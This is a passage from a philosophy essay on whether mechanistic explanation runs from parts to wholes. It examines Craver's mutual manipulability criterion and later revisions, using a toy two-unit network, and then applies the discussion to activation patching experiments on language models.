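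3. Mutual manipulability is symmetric. If A and B meet the two conditions, so do B and A.
4. Explanation is not symmetric. The mechanism explains the phenomenon, and the phenomenon does not explain the mechanism.
5. So the constitutive relation, as Craver spells it out, cannot be what makes the explanation run from the mechanism to the phenomenon.

Craver could reject the fourth step, and according to Schindler he was willing to. In correspondence in 2012, he suggested taking "produces" as a metaphor for "makes up", and he was ready to accept an "explanatory pluralism" on which phenomena might explain mechanisms too. This second-hand report of private correspondence is weak evidence of Craver's considered view. The position is also problematic because it would allow us to explain why the small network's weights are 2 and 0 by saying that the network doubles its input, though weights of 1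 and 1 would also double it.

### Three attempts to restore the direction

One of three other replies Schindler considers appeals to parthood, which is asymmetric. If a neuron is part of a brain, the brain is not part of the neuron. Craver requires components to be parts, so he could say that explanation runs from parts to wholes. Schindler answers that Craver cannot use this reply, because a symmetric relation cannot also be a part-whole relation.

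This objection seems weak. "Is married to" is symmetric, but "is married to and older than" is not. Similarly, a relation that consists of parthood plus mutual manipulability is asymmetric, even though mutual manipulability is symmetric. Craver would only have to apply the word "symmetric" to the dependence within the relation rather than to the whole relation.

The reply that parthood supplies the direction of explanation has a different problem, because parthood distinguishes the part from the whole without showing why explanations should start from the part. A molecule in the rim of a rolling wheel travels down the hill because the wheel does, which seems to explain the part's behavior by the whole's. If parthood does supply the direction, then interventions do not, so the reply saves Craver's account of mechanisms but does not help interventionism.

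Another reply draws an analogy with the ideal gas law. The equation is symmetric, but the direction of explanation depends on the apparatus. Similarly, the part might explain the whole in a bottom-up experiment, and the whole might explain the part in a top-down one. Schindler accepts this for two parts at the same level but not for a part and a whole, because he thinks it makes little or no sense to say that the phenomenon explains the mechanism.

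Explaining a part by the whole is not obviously senseless. A neuroscientist might well say, "This brain region is active because she is doing a memory task." But the explanans here is that she began the task, which is an earlier cause of the activity. Likewise, in the small network, h1 is 1 because x is 1, not because the network computes 2x. When a top-down experiment consists of engaging the system, it yields an ordinary causal explanation that starts from the input, not an explanation of the part by the whole. This supports Schindler's verdict on the gas analogy, but it also suggests that Craver's criterion is less symmetric than either of them assumes.

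The most promising reply treats mutual manipulability as a test for constitutive relevance, not a definition of it. A paternity test, for example, can analyse the two DNA samples in either order, although only one of the two people is the father. Schindler agrees that a test can be symmetric even if the relation it detects is not, but he has two objections to reading Craver this way.

The first is that Craver wanted his account to clarify the relation between mechanism and phenomenon and to set norms for good explanations, as well as to provide a test. Schindler thinks that this requires at least a partial answer to what an explanation is, which is a metaphysical question. He borrows Michael Strevens's argument against Woodward that anyone who gives the meaning of a class of claims has thereby said what makes them true.

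The evidence about Craver's intentions is mixed. He says he builds his account from the experimental strategies neuroscientists use to test for relevance. He told Schindler that he wanted to explicate the meaning of the relation, but Schindler also notes that, according to Mark Couch, Craver endorsed the test reading to Couch. The point about norms also seems hasty, because a court can insist on a paternity test without holding that the test defines fatherhood.

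Schindler's second objection is that the test would be redundant. Whether the heart is relevant depends on the contrast we have in mind. If we compare completing word stems with having no cognitive capacities at all, a beating heart does seem to make part of the difference. So once we have chosen what to explain, he argues, we can look for its causes in the usual way and don't need the top-down condition.

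I don't think the choice of contrast can do all of this work.

Suppose we want to know why someone completed a word stem correctly rather than incorrectly. A drastic change in heart rate could still make that difference, so something other than the contrast has to exclude the heart. Even if the test were redundant, that would not make explanation symmetric.

The argument is therefore strong against anyone who holds that the relation between mechanism and phenomenon is just mutual manipulability. It has little force against someone who uses mutual manipulability only as a test for that relation, which is closer to Craver's later position. According to Baumgartner and Casini, *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) separates what constitutive relevance is, which it identifies as "causal betweenness", from how experimenters discover it. But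 a test that works in both directions cannot establish which way the explanation runs, so the direction still has to come from whatever the test detects.

Schindler recommends abandoning mutual manipulability and keeping only the bottom-up claims, understood as ordinary causal claims in Woodward's sense. This restores the asymmetry too easily. Leaving the top-down claims out of the theory does not make them false, and if they are true, an interventionist who defines explanation by manipulability claims has no principled reason to ignore half of them. It would be much better to show that the top-down claims are not true.

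### Why nobody can intervene on the whole alone

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nothing can satisfy the top-down condition if "ideal intervention" has Woodward's meaning. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Together these events constitute the folding.

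Suppose someone touches the plant to manipulate the folding. The folding supervenes on what happens in the cells, so it cannot change unless something in the cells changes too, such as the release of potassium. By interventionist standards, the touch then causes both the folding and the release. Most mechanists deny that constitution is causation, so on their view the touch cannot affect one by way of the other and must affect each by a separate route. But an ideal intervention on the folding can affect the release only by way of the folding, so the touch is not an ideal intervention.

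A manipulation is "fat-handed" if it changes two variables at once by separate routes. The argument extends beyond the Mimosa and touch, because anything that changes a whole must also change some of the parts on which the whole supervenes. Baumgartner and Casini credit the same result to a 2015 article by Romero. Kistler also accepts it in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*. If Craver's criterion makes an ideal top-down intervention necessary for relevance, and there are no such interventions, then no part is relevant to anything its whole does.

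In the small network we can check this directly. Let a1 and a2 be the numbers by which the hidden units multiply the input, both of which are 1, and let w1 and w2 be the weights, which are 2 and 0. The function is then

y = (w1·a1 + w2·a2)·x = (2·1 + 0·1)·x = 2x

Besides changing a weight, an experimenter could turn 2x into 3x by raising a1 to 1.5, rewriting the output unit or adding a third hidden unit, but these all change the parts too.

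Raising w2 to 1 changes the function but leaves w1 at 2. Baumgartner and Gebharter allow that such a manipulation may count as an ideal intervention on the whole with respect to the unchanged part, but it cannot satisfy the top-down condition, which requires the part to change. To change w1 along with the function, an experimenter has to change w1 directly, which makes the intervention fat-handed.

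Responding to a related criticism by Baumgartner and Casini, Piccinini says in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* that Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention obviously does not apply to constitutive relevance, and that Craver introduced a different one for this purpose. This reply does not seem to help. Craver's version requires that an ideal intervention on one variable change the other, if at all, only via the change in the first, and the touch does not meet this requirement. Baumgartner and Gebharter also cite Bert Leuridan's argument that every intervention of Craver's kind is one of Woodward's kind.

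Baumgartner and Casini report a subtler objection from Woodward. He denies that the touch is a common cause of the folding and the release, because an experimenter should be able to fix the two effects of a common cause independently, and supervenience rules this out. Baumgartner and Casini answer that it doesn't matter whether we call the touch a common cause, since the routes are different as long as the folding and the cellular events are different things.

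That condition matters, however, because someone might hold that the folding simply is the organised activity of the cells, or that the function 2x is what the units and weights jointly do. There would then be only one thing to manipulate, and the intervention would not be fat-handed. But this would not restore the direction of explanation either, since nothing explains itself.

### Mutual causation and amended interventions

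Leuridan proposed in 2012 that parts and wholes cause each other. On Woodward's theory of causation, mutual manipulability would seem to amount to causation in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this follows if we give up the assumption that constitution is not causal. Giving up that assumption also blocks their argument, because a manipulation of the whole could then affect the part through its effect on the whole.

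They point out that the resulting causal structure would be strange, because every component would form a loop with the whole that contains it, and influence would pass around the loop instantaneously. As Schindler notes, symmetry alone is no objection to calling a relation causal, since causal feedback is common in neurobiology. But ordinary feedback takes time, which gives each step a direction. The temperature of a room at noon explains why the heating comes on a minute later, and the heating explains why the room is warmer at half past twelve. A loop between a part and a whole has no such steps, so Schindler is right that Leuridan's proposal does not solve the problem of direction.

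In 2011, Woodward instead relaxed the definition of an intervention so that a manipulation of X may also affect Y through variables related to X by supervenience. Touching the Mimosa then counts as an intervention on the folding after all. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the amended theory, as they reconstruct it, again makes parts and wholes cause each other. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, reaches a similar result from an extended notion of intervention and welcomes it, concluding that an important subset of the relations between levels is causal.

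Baumgartner and Gebharter prefer to add a requirement about time. For X to cause Y, it must be possible to intervene so that X changes strictly before Y does. A whole and its parts change together, so neither causes the other, but under Woodward's relaxed definition each can still be manipulated through the other. This makes Craver's criterion consistent, but it uses a rule about timing to decide that constitution is not causal.

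None of these theories favours the mechanism over the behaviour. The original definition rules out top-down interventions that change the parts, but the same reasoning appears to rule out bottom-up interventions that change the whole. If raising w1 to 3 changes the function, and w1 does not cause the function, then the manipulation does not affect the function by a causal route through w1. Glauer claims that bottom-up interventions are impossible. Baumgartner and Gebharter reject this claim because one can change a part without changing the whole. That is true, but such an intervention cannot show that the part matters to the whole.

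If we read "explains" as "would change the other under an ideal intervention", the theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Part explains whole? | Whole explains part? |
|---|---|---|
| original definition, constitution not causal | no | no |
| original definition, constitution causal (Leuridan) | yes | yes |
| amended definition (Woodward) | yes | yes |
| amended definition with the rule about time | yes, but not as a cause | yes, but not as a cause |

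The symmetry that worried Schindler may therefore be only apparent, because top-down manipulation of a whole may not be a real manipulation of it. But an interventionist who argues this must also give up bottom-up manipulation, and relaxing the definition to allow bottom-up manipulation would allow top-down manipulation too.

### An asymmetry that remains

Baumgartner and Gebharter identify one difference between the two directions. Parts can change without any change in the whole, but the whole cannot change without some change in its parts. The small network's weights and units are related to its function in this way.

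They use this difference as evidence of constitution. When an experimenter touches a Mimosa and finds that both the folding and the potassium release change, she could suppose that the touch has two separate effects. A model with constitution and a model with only common causes predict the same correlations. But suppose she then finds many other causes of the folding, and every one of them also affects the cells. If the folding and the cellular events were just separate effects, we would expect her to find a cause of the folding alone eventually. Constitution explains why she doesn't. The inference remains fallible, since the next experiment might find such a cause. Baumgartner and Casini have since built a theory of constitution, No De-Coupling, on the same idea.

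This difference is not enough in general to determine the direction of explanation, as a flagpole example shows. If the sun stays at 45°, a pole and its shadow have the same length. Whether the pole is taller than 10 m cannot change without a change in the shadow's length, but the shadow can shrink from 12 m to 11 m while the pole remains taller than 10 m. The shadow's length is related to this fact about the pole as the weights are related to the function, but it does not explain why the pole is taller than 10 m.

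In the flagpole case, an interventionist can show the asymmetry by moving the sun, which changes the shadow without changing the pole. No similar intervention can change a function without changing the full set of weights and units that make it up.

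## Revised theories of mechanistic explanation and the direction they give

Craver's original criterion required an experiment that nobody can do, because changing a whole also changes some of its parts directly. In their 2021 revision, Craver and colleagues reply that scientists were never doing that experiment. Someone who taps a worm on the head and records from its neurons is starting the worm's response, not manipulating the whole of it, and the neurons fire after the tap.

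### Behaviour as a process from input to output

In the revised theory, a behaviour is a process that begins with an input and ends with an output. For example, when something touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, touch-sensitive neurons, including one called ALML, fire, signals pass through other neurons to the muscles, and the worm backs away. A part is constitutively relevant to the behaviour if it lies causally between the input and the output, meaning that the input helps to produce the part's activity, which in turn helps to produce the output.

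Craver and colleagues propose four conditions that are jointly enough to establish causal betweenness, and call them "matched interlevel experiments":

- Inhibit the part and supply the input, and the output changes or fails to appear. A worm without a working ALML neuron does not back up when tapped.
- Stimulate the part, and the output appears. Current delivered to ALML makes the worm back up.
- Supply the input and observe the part while the output appears, and the part is active. ALML fires when the worm responds to a tap.
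- The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third and falls in an overlapping range.

The fourth condition deals with two kinds of mistake. One is treating different activities as the same because both can be called "activating" a neuron. A tap might make a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, for example, while an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. The other is ignoring how much a quantity changes. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing never does. Firing rate therefore does not link brushing to the neuron's death, although brushing affects the rate and the rate affects survival.

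In the small network, h1 meets all four conditions. It had already passed the inhibition and observation tests under Craver's original criterion, and setting it to 1 while x is 0 changes y from 0 to 2. Setting h1 to 5 would violate the matching condition, because no input raises it that high. The unit h2 fails the first two tests.

Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim, so the theory gives explanation a clear direction. The input explains the part's activity, and the part's activity explains the output. Overwriting the output changes neither the input nor the part's activity.

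Craver and colleagues think this direction comes from production. One event has to produce the next, and the results of interventions are only evidence that it does. Craver has thus returned to production, which Schindler says he gave up in 2007. Craver and colleagues admit that philosophers still disagree about what production is. Mechanisms that work by inhibition are a known difficulty, since they make something happen by stopping something else. An interventionist can accept the direction without accepting this view of production, because ideal interventions already reveal the direction of each step.

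### Kidneys, bicycles and weights

A part can fail the tests and still be relevant, and Craver and colleagues give two examples. Either kidney can regulate blood plasma on its own, so if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the inhibition experiment shows no effect unless the system is under heavy load. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the two pedal cranks. Removing the bracket makes pedalling useless, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling does not change it.

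The small network's weights resemble the bracket. Setting the weight on h1 to 0 removes the output, but raising it while x is 0 does not affect the output, and switching x on does not change the weight. Like Craver's original criterion, the tests therefore do not establish that this weight is relevant.

Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as causally between pedalling and moving, because it takes part in an event that happens between them. Baumgartner and Casini object that this places the bracket between them in time but not causally. They compare the bracket to the oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match starts the fire only if there is oxygen, but the match does not cause the oxygen. If every such standing condition counted as a constituent, then gravity, road friction and mild weather would be constituents of cycling.

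Craver's 2007 theory could exclude these because they are not parts of the bicycle. The 2021 theory drops the requirement that constituents be parts of an acting whole. The 2021 paper presents this as a side benefit, but it looks more like a disadvantage, because it is hard to see how the theory can now include the bracket, or a network's weights, and leave out gravity.

### A part that passes every test and transmits nothing

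Baumgartner and Casini also argue that a part can pass all the tests without being causally between the input and the output in the sense the theory needs. Passing the tests establishes that the input can affect the part and that the part can affect the output, and two of the three experiments would be enough for that. But the theory needs the part to belong to a productive process from input to output, which requires more. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug cannot bring testosterone below that threshold, it has no effect on hair growth by this route, even though both causal links exist.

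Their counterexample has an input, an output, the part under test and a second part, which we can call the bypass. All four are either 0 or 1, and the bypass always copies the input. What the others do depends on the background conditions, of which there are three possible settings:

| Context | Value of the part | Value of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 1 | 1 only if the part and the bypass are both 1 |
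| 2 | always 0 | copies the part |
| 3 | copies the input | copies the bypass |

Suppose that an experimenter happens to run each experiment in a different context:

- In context 1, she switches the input on. The bypass and the part are both 1, so the output is 1. She then sets the part to 0, and the output drops to 0. The part passes the inhibition test.
- In context 2, the part and the output are both 0. She sets the part to 1, and the output becomes 1. The part passes the stimulation test.
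- In context 3, she switches the input on, and the part and the output both become 1. The part passes the observation test.

The values also match, since the part is always 0 or 1. Yet the input never affects the output through the part. In contexts 1 and 2, changing the input does not change the part. In context 3 it does, but the output depends on the bypass, not the part.

A better test is to stay in one context, hold the bypass at the value it had before the change, and switch the input. In this example the output never changes. If the experimenter instead holds the part fixed and leaves the bypass free, switching the input in context 3 changes the output, so the influence passes through the bypass rather than the part.

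The counterexample defeats the criterion as worded, but the criterion seems easy to repair, because the part cannot pass all three tests in any single context if each experiment includes a control run without the manipulation. The example also does not change the direction of explanation, since the part affects the output in contexts 1 and 2 and the output does not affect the part in any context.

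### What changing the input leaves alone

Baumgartner and Casini's other main objection is more relevant to direction. They argue that the 2021 theory turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation. Everything in the theory is an ordinary cause or effect. The relation between input and output, which was supposed to be the behaviour, no longer depends on anything, and changing the input does not change it.

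This seems right. The theory gives the direction of explanation for a single output and for a difference between outputs, but causation had already supplied it in both cases. The theory does not determine whether the parts explain the function or the function explains the parts.

One could try to recover the function by treating it as a list of outputs, one for each input. The small network's list has two entries, 0 for x = 0 and 2 for x = 1. Raising the weight on h1 to 3 changes the second entry to 3, while overwriting that output leaves the weight alone. The weight therefore explains the second entry, and the entry does not explain the weight. (The first entry is 0 whatever the weights are.)

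Explaining each entry separately explains the function only if nothing is then left to explain. With two entries, it is hard to say what would be left. If there are more inputs than anyone could list, the fact that the system doubles all of them does seem to need a more general explanation, though it would help a great deal that the same weight appears in the explanation of every entry. This reply works for one weight at a time, and it still doesn't provide a way to intervene on the function alone.

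### Earlier and later stages of the whole

The 2021 theory places the input and output outside the process, and at no higher level than the parts. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel keeps the distinction between levels and divides the whole's activity into stages. Her example is a mouse in the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden under the surface. The mouse enters the pool, turns left, and later finds the platform. Its hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, is active along the way.

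An activity of a part is constitutively relevant, on her account, if it meets three conditions:

- It is a spatial part of what the whole is doing, and happens while the whole is doing it.
- Some stage of the whole's activity causes it.
- It causes some stage of the whole's activity.

The hippocampus passes both causal tests for constitutive relevance. If the mouse had entered the pool at a different place, its hippocampus would have been active in a different way, and if that activity had been different, the mouse might have found the platform later. A normal mouse's stomach fails both tests. But Krickel allows that if a mouse had a weak stomach that growled when the mouse moved fast and affected how it moved, the growling would be constitutively relevant.

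Woodward's relaxed definition of an intervention implies that wholes and parts cause each other. Krickel accepts this definition but avoids the result by requiring causes and effects to be wholly distinct events. For example, a left turn and later activity in the hippocampus do not overlap in time, so the turn can cause the activity.

Her conditions concern particular events, but no one can intervene on a swim that is over. She suggests comparing swims that differ only in what the hippocampus did at one moment, and repeating this with many mice before drawing a general conclusion. The first part to act also has no earlier stage to cause it, and the last part has no later stage to affect, so she proposes dividing the stages more finely. That may be possible for a mouse, but in the small network the stages can't be divided further than a single multiplication.

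Every causal step in this account has a direction, but parts have no explanatory priority over wholes. An early stage of the whole explains the part's activity, which in turn explains a later stage of the whole. For example, activity in a mouse's hippocampus explains why the mouse found the platform, and where the mouse had been swimming explains why its hippocampus was active in that way. Both are good explanations, and they don't conflict because they are about different times.

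It is also unclear whether the early stage causes what follows as a stage of the whole. The left turn consists partly of what the mouse's brain and muscles were doing at that moment, and those activities might account for everything the hippocampus did next. Krickel acknowledges that her account implies causation from wholes to parts and that this worry needs an answer, but she does not try to give one in the paper. Like the 2021 theory, hers does not cover the input-output function, which has no earlier and later stages.

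### A coupling that no cause can break

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, No De-Coupling, does apply to functions. It takes the fact that defeated mutual manipulability, that nobody can change the whole alone, and makes it the mark of constitution. Something is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it belongs to a set of variables that meets four conditions:

- Parthood: what the variables in the set describe is a spatial and temporal part of the phenomenon.
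- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon among the variables under study is also a cause of at least one member of the set.
- Minimality: no member can be removed without breaking the coupling.
- No de-coupling: the coupling survives however many further variables somebody adds to the study.

In the small network, let the phenomenon be the slope of the function, which is the sum of the two weights as long as the hidden units copy the input. Anything that changes the slope changes at least one weight, so the set of both weights is coupled to it. Neither weight is redundant. An edit to h2's weight alone changes the slope, so the set that contains only h1's weight is not coupled. Adding other causes of the slope, such as more training or a hardware fault, does not help to break the coupling, because they too have to act on a weight. (Adding a third hidden unit would break it, and that unit's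 weight would then have to join the set.)

Both weights, including the one that is 0, therefore count as constituents of the function. This makes sense because the function depends on that weight's value, even though h2 contributes nothing to any output.

Baumgartner and Casini say that the bicycle's bracket, by contrast, is not a constituent of the bicycle's movement, because the two are independent and share no causes. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that the bracket influences the movement, because anything that damages the bracket would then also affect the movement.

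Krickel has a more general doubt about theories of this kind. If somebody stops a moving car by hitting it with a huge hammer, the blow also breaks the windscreen, and she asks what distinguishes the windscreen from a real component. The minimality condition seems to answer this. Every way of stopping the car also stops the wheels, so a set that includes the wheels does not need the windscreen. She also argues that constitution is only ever inferred from failed attempts to break the coupling. This is harder to answer, and Baumgartner and Casini accept that the evidence is inductive.

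The definition is not symmetric, since raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the parts without changing the whole, but nothing changes the whole without changing the parts. Baumgartner and Casini use the theory to show that constitution is not causation and to separate constituents from everything else. They do not argue that explanation runs from the side that can vary on its own to the side that cannot. In their view, constitution explains why nobody can break the coupling, which is a separate question from whether the weights explain the slope.

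The extra step would also need support, because a pole's shadow has the same freedom relative to the pole's being taller than 10 m, yet explains nothing about the pole. The shadow is excluded here because it is not a part of the pole. No De-Coupling supplies a demarcation, and any direction it gives must come from its parthood condition.

### Direction from parthood

Ylikoski argues that the direction of constitutive explanation comes from parthood. On his account, a constitutive explanation shows how a system's components and their organisation give it a certain capacity in certain circumstances. Comparing cases shows which components are relevant to the capacity, but the explanation has a direction because the parts can exist without the system, while the system cannot exist without some parts.

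He also argues that a capacity is distinct from its basis, as it must be if either is to explain the other. If fragility were identical to one molecular structure and also to another, the two structures would be identical, which is absurd. He concedes that this argument is weaker for the complete set of one particular object's capacities, which we could identify with its parts and their organisation.

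The claim about existence is true of loose parts, since the small network's units could lie in a box of spare components without doubling any input. But Ylikoski's explanans also includes the organisation of the parts, which reverses the asymmetry. Units wired in this way, with weights of 2 and 0, must double their input, so the full explanans cannot exist without the explanandum. The explanandum can exist without that explanans, because weights of 1 and 1 would also produce the doubling.

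Ylikoski could still claim that a capacity needs some basis or other, but this kind of dependence holds in both directions, because anything with a complete basis for a capacity also has that capacity.

The remaining asymmetry is that the parts make up the system, and not the reverse. He thinks we can learn about constitution by thinking about building, just as interventionists can learn about causation by thinking about manipulation, without defining one as the other. For example, leaving training aside, an engineer who wants a network that doubles its input has to choose weights that will do it, because she cannot install the doubling first and then read off the weights.

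This is the most plausible form of the view because it ties the direction of explanation to what people can do. But intervening on the parts is also intervening on the system, so an engineer who chooses the weights is choosing the function. The order in which she works shows which description she can act on, but showing that explanation must follow the same order would take a further argument.

Another objection is that the parthood relation is too easy to satisfy. In *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, Weinberger (2017) imagines that X causes Y and Y causes Z, and calls the whole chain C. Y is a part of C, and neither causes the other, but naming the chain has not created a new explanatory relation between them. Ylikoski could reply that C is not a capacity, and that the part has to make a difference to a capacity. This answers the example, but it adds a relevance condition to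 parthood, and relevance was not supposed to supply the direction of explanation.

### Explanation without levels

Weinberger uses the chain to argue against theories like causal betweenness, specifically Harinen's version, which the 2021 theory closely follows. He argues that we can relabel the input, part and output as X, Y and Z without losing anything of explanatory value, and that all the explanatory relations hold between causes and effects at one level. He claims that existing theories have not shown that there are distinctively mechanistic explanations, but leaves open whether there are any.

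He argues that parts are still worth studying because they are intermediate causes, and we can learn from them when a causal relation would continue to hold. His example is a drug that lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure, and that may work better in people whose blood pressure is high. The question is whether its makers should develop a second drug to keep blood pressure down.

Suppose, for example, that the drug raises blood pressure from normal to high, and that it lowers cholesterol by 10 points at normal blood pressure and by 30 points at high blood pressure. Suppose also that blood pressure has no effect on cholesterol without the drug.

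| Drug | Blood pressure | Fall in cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| not taken | normal | 0 |
| taken | rises to high | 30 |
| taken | held at normal | 10 |
| not taken | raised to high by other means | 0 |

The total effect is 30 points. The natural direct effect, a measure due to Pearl, is the effect the drug would have if blood pressure stayed where it would have been without the drug. Here it is 10 points. The indirect effect is the effect of changing blood pressure as the drug would, but without giving the patient the drug. Here it is 0. The two do not add up to the total because the remaining 20 points require both the drug and high blood pressure. The second drug would still be worth developing, since the first would continue to lower cholesterol by 10 points.

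This also gives a reason for the matching condition. To find out whether closing a refrigerator door turns off the light by pressing a button, one can open the door and press the button by hand. The test works because the hand puts the button in the same state as closing the door would.

On this approach, the direction of explanation is no harder to find than it was for the flagpole, because only causes and effects are involved. But the approach may leave the original question unanswered. Siegel and Craver extend their point about the gas law to models of vision based on Bayes' rule, a formula for combining new evidence with prior expectations. Such a model can explain why someone saw a green circle, but not why the visual system follows the rule.

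Weinberger replies to such arguments that a different explanandum does not guarantee a different kind of explanation. Intermediate causes alone might explain a regularity between input and output. In the small network, the explanation would be that x sets h1 and the output unit counts h1 twice. This explanation is good and entirely causal, but it derives the function from the steps, and derivation alone does not show which explains which. To establish the direction of explanation for the function as a whole, Weinberger would need something like the list of outputs, or an argument that a regularity depends on its intermediate steps in a way that they do not depend on it.

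| Theory | Source of asymmetry | Sense of behaviour covered | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal betweenness, Craver and colleagues | causation from input to part to output | one output, or a difference between outputs | leaves out the input-output function |
| stages of the whole, Krickel | causation from earlier to later events | one run of the behaviour | the whole explains the part as readily as the part explains the whole |
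| No De-Coupling, Baumgartner and Casini | the parthood condition, if anything | input-output function | identifies constituents without showing that they do the explaining |
| parthood, Ylikoski | parts can exist without the system | input-output function, as a capacity | organised parts cannot exist without the capacity |
| intermediate causes, Weinberger | ordinary causation | one output, or a difference between outputs | gives the function a derivation but no direction |

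## Experiments that patch a network's activations

A researcher cannot change a network's whole function without changing its parts, but can change one activation and let the rest of the computation proceed. In activation patching, the new value comes from a different run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes the experiment as using two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher gives it the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

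Researchers usually call the run that shows the behaviour of interest the clean run, and the other one the corrupted run. They often report the result as a share of the difference between the two:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same measure of the output, taken in a different run. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean output. In the small network, let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input be 0:

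| Run | h1 | h2 | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (x = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| corrupted (x = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| corrupted, with h1 from the clean run | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| corrupted, with h2 from the clean run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| corrupted, with y from the clean run | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Copying h1 changes y, but copying y leaves both hidden units at 0. Within one forward pass (one computation from input to output), each layer depends only on earlier layers, so changing the output cannot change a hidden unit. The barrier in the flagpole example showed the same asymmetry, since it removed the shadow without changing the pole's height. For a single output, or a difference between two outputs, the direction of explanation is therefore as well established in a large network as in this one.

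Patching shows a researcher which earlier activations matter. It does not reveal this direction, because she already relies on the order of computation when she overwrites an activation.

### Recording and the last layer

She could not have learned this by recording the activations without changing any. Both h1 and h2 go from 0 to 1 when x does, so further recordings would never distinguish between them.

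Patching, too, can fail to show how much each unit contributes. If we copy both hidden units from the clean run, the score is 1, and it would still be 1 if the weights were 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a general version of this for language models. If two prompts line up word by word, copying a whole layer at every position has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. The same is true of copying the readout, the last state before the output, because everything the input contributes has to pass through these states.

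A researcher who patches the readout therefore knows in advance that the score will be 1. The resulting explanation is true and stable, and it runs in the right direction, because overwriting the output does not change the readout. But it amounts to saying that the model answered "Paris" because its last state was one that leads to "Paris", which is close to a phenomenal model. The explanation still meets interventionism's current conditions, so meeting them gives an explanation a direction but does not make it informative.

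We learn more from a patch that could have failed. Tanyel and Ayvaz use film reviews that differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Early in the network, copying the state at either word alone moves the model's verdict about half as far as copying the whole layer. So the model still represents the sentiment separately at the two words at this stage, which we could not have learned from the perfect score for the whole layer.

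### Differences between prompts

Every patching score concerns a difference between two runs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A researcher who patches between these prompts can find components that respond differently to the two people, but will miss any component that makes the answer a country, because it plays the same role in both.

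The prompts a researcher chooses determine what she can find. To study "The Colosseum is in", she could patch in activations from "The Louvre is in" to find which parts of the network process the landmark, or from an Italian version of the prompt to find which parts track the language. A network's weights are the same in all its runs, so they always count as background under Ylikoski's rule for contrasts. No activation patch can therefore show that a weight matters.

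In the small network, one pair of runs covers every input. A language model accepts far too many inputs to cover this way, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results do not extend to prompts unlike the ones tested. Even a complete set of patches would explain only a long list of differences between outputs, and the parts would explain the function only if explaining those differences is enough.

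### Patching beside matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues' matched interlevel experiments require a researcher to inhibit a part, stimulate it and observe it, all within its normal range of activity. The standard techniques for networks meet these conditions unevenly:

| Technique | Condition it can meet | Is the part's value normal? |
|---|---|---|
| recording an activation | observation | yes |
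| patching a clean value into a corrupted run | stimulation | yes, taken by itself |
| patching a corrupted value into a clean run | inhibition | yes, taken by itself |
| ablation that sets the activation to 0 | inhibition | only if 0 is a value it ordinarily takes |
| ablation that sets it to an average | inhibition | roughly, though perhaps no input produces the average |
| steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activation | stimulation | depends on the size of the vector |

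Inhibiting a part and stimulating it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a unit C that takes input from two others, A and B. Suppose all three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If C turns on only when both A and B are on, restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect on C, but removing A from the clean run turns C off. If either input is enough, restoring A turns C on, but removing it has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of these experiments will overlook A in one of the two circuits.

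Many researchers patch in only one direction. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies and listed each under a single direction. Four studies removed information from a clean run, and three restored it to a corrupted run.

The matching condition seems to get even less attention. A patched value is normal for the part, because some input produced it, but there may be no input that produces it together with the other values in the run. In the table for the small network, patching h1 gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, a combination that never occurs without patching. This is harmless when the output unit only adds up its inputs, but it may not be in a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a circuit, under which patching should restore the behaviour,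 ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

Patching has one advantage over the experiments it resembles, because a whole unit scores above 0 only if the input changes it and that same change affects the output. In Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample, a part passed each test in a different context, although the input never affected the output through it. Suppose we instead copy that part's value from a run with the input on into a run with the input off, keeping the context the same. In context 1, the part has the same value in both runs, so the patch changes nothing. In context 2, the input does not affect the output, so there is no difference to explain. In context 3, the part's value differs, but the output copies the bypass, so patching the part scores 0 and patching the bypass scores 1.

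### The circuit for indirect objects

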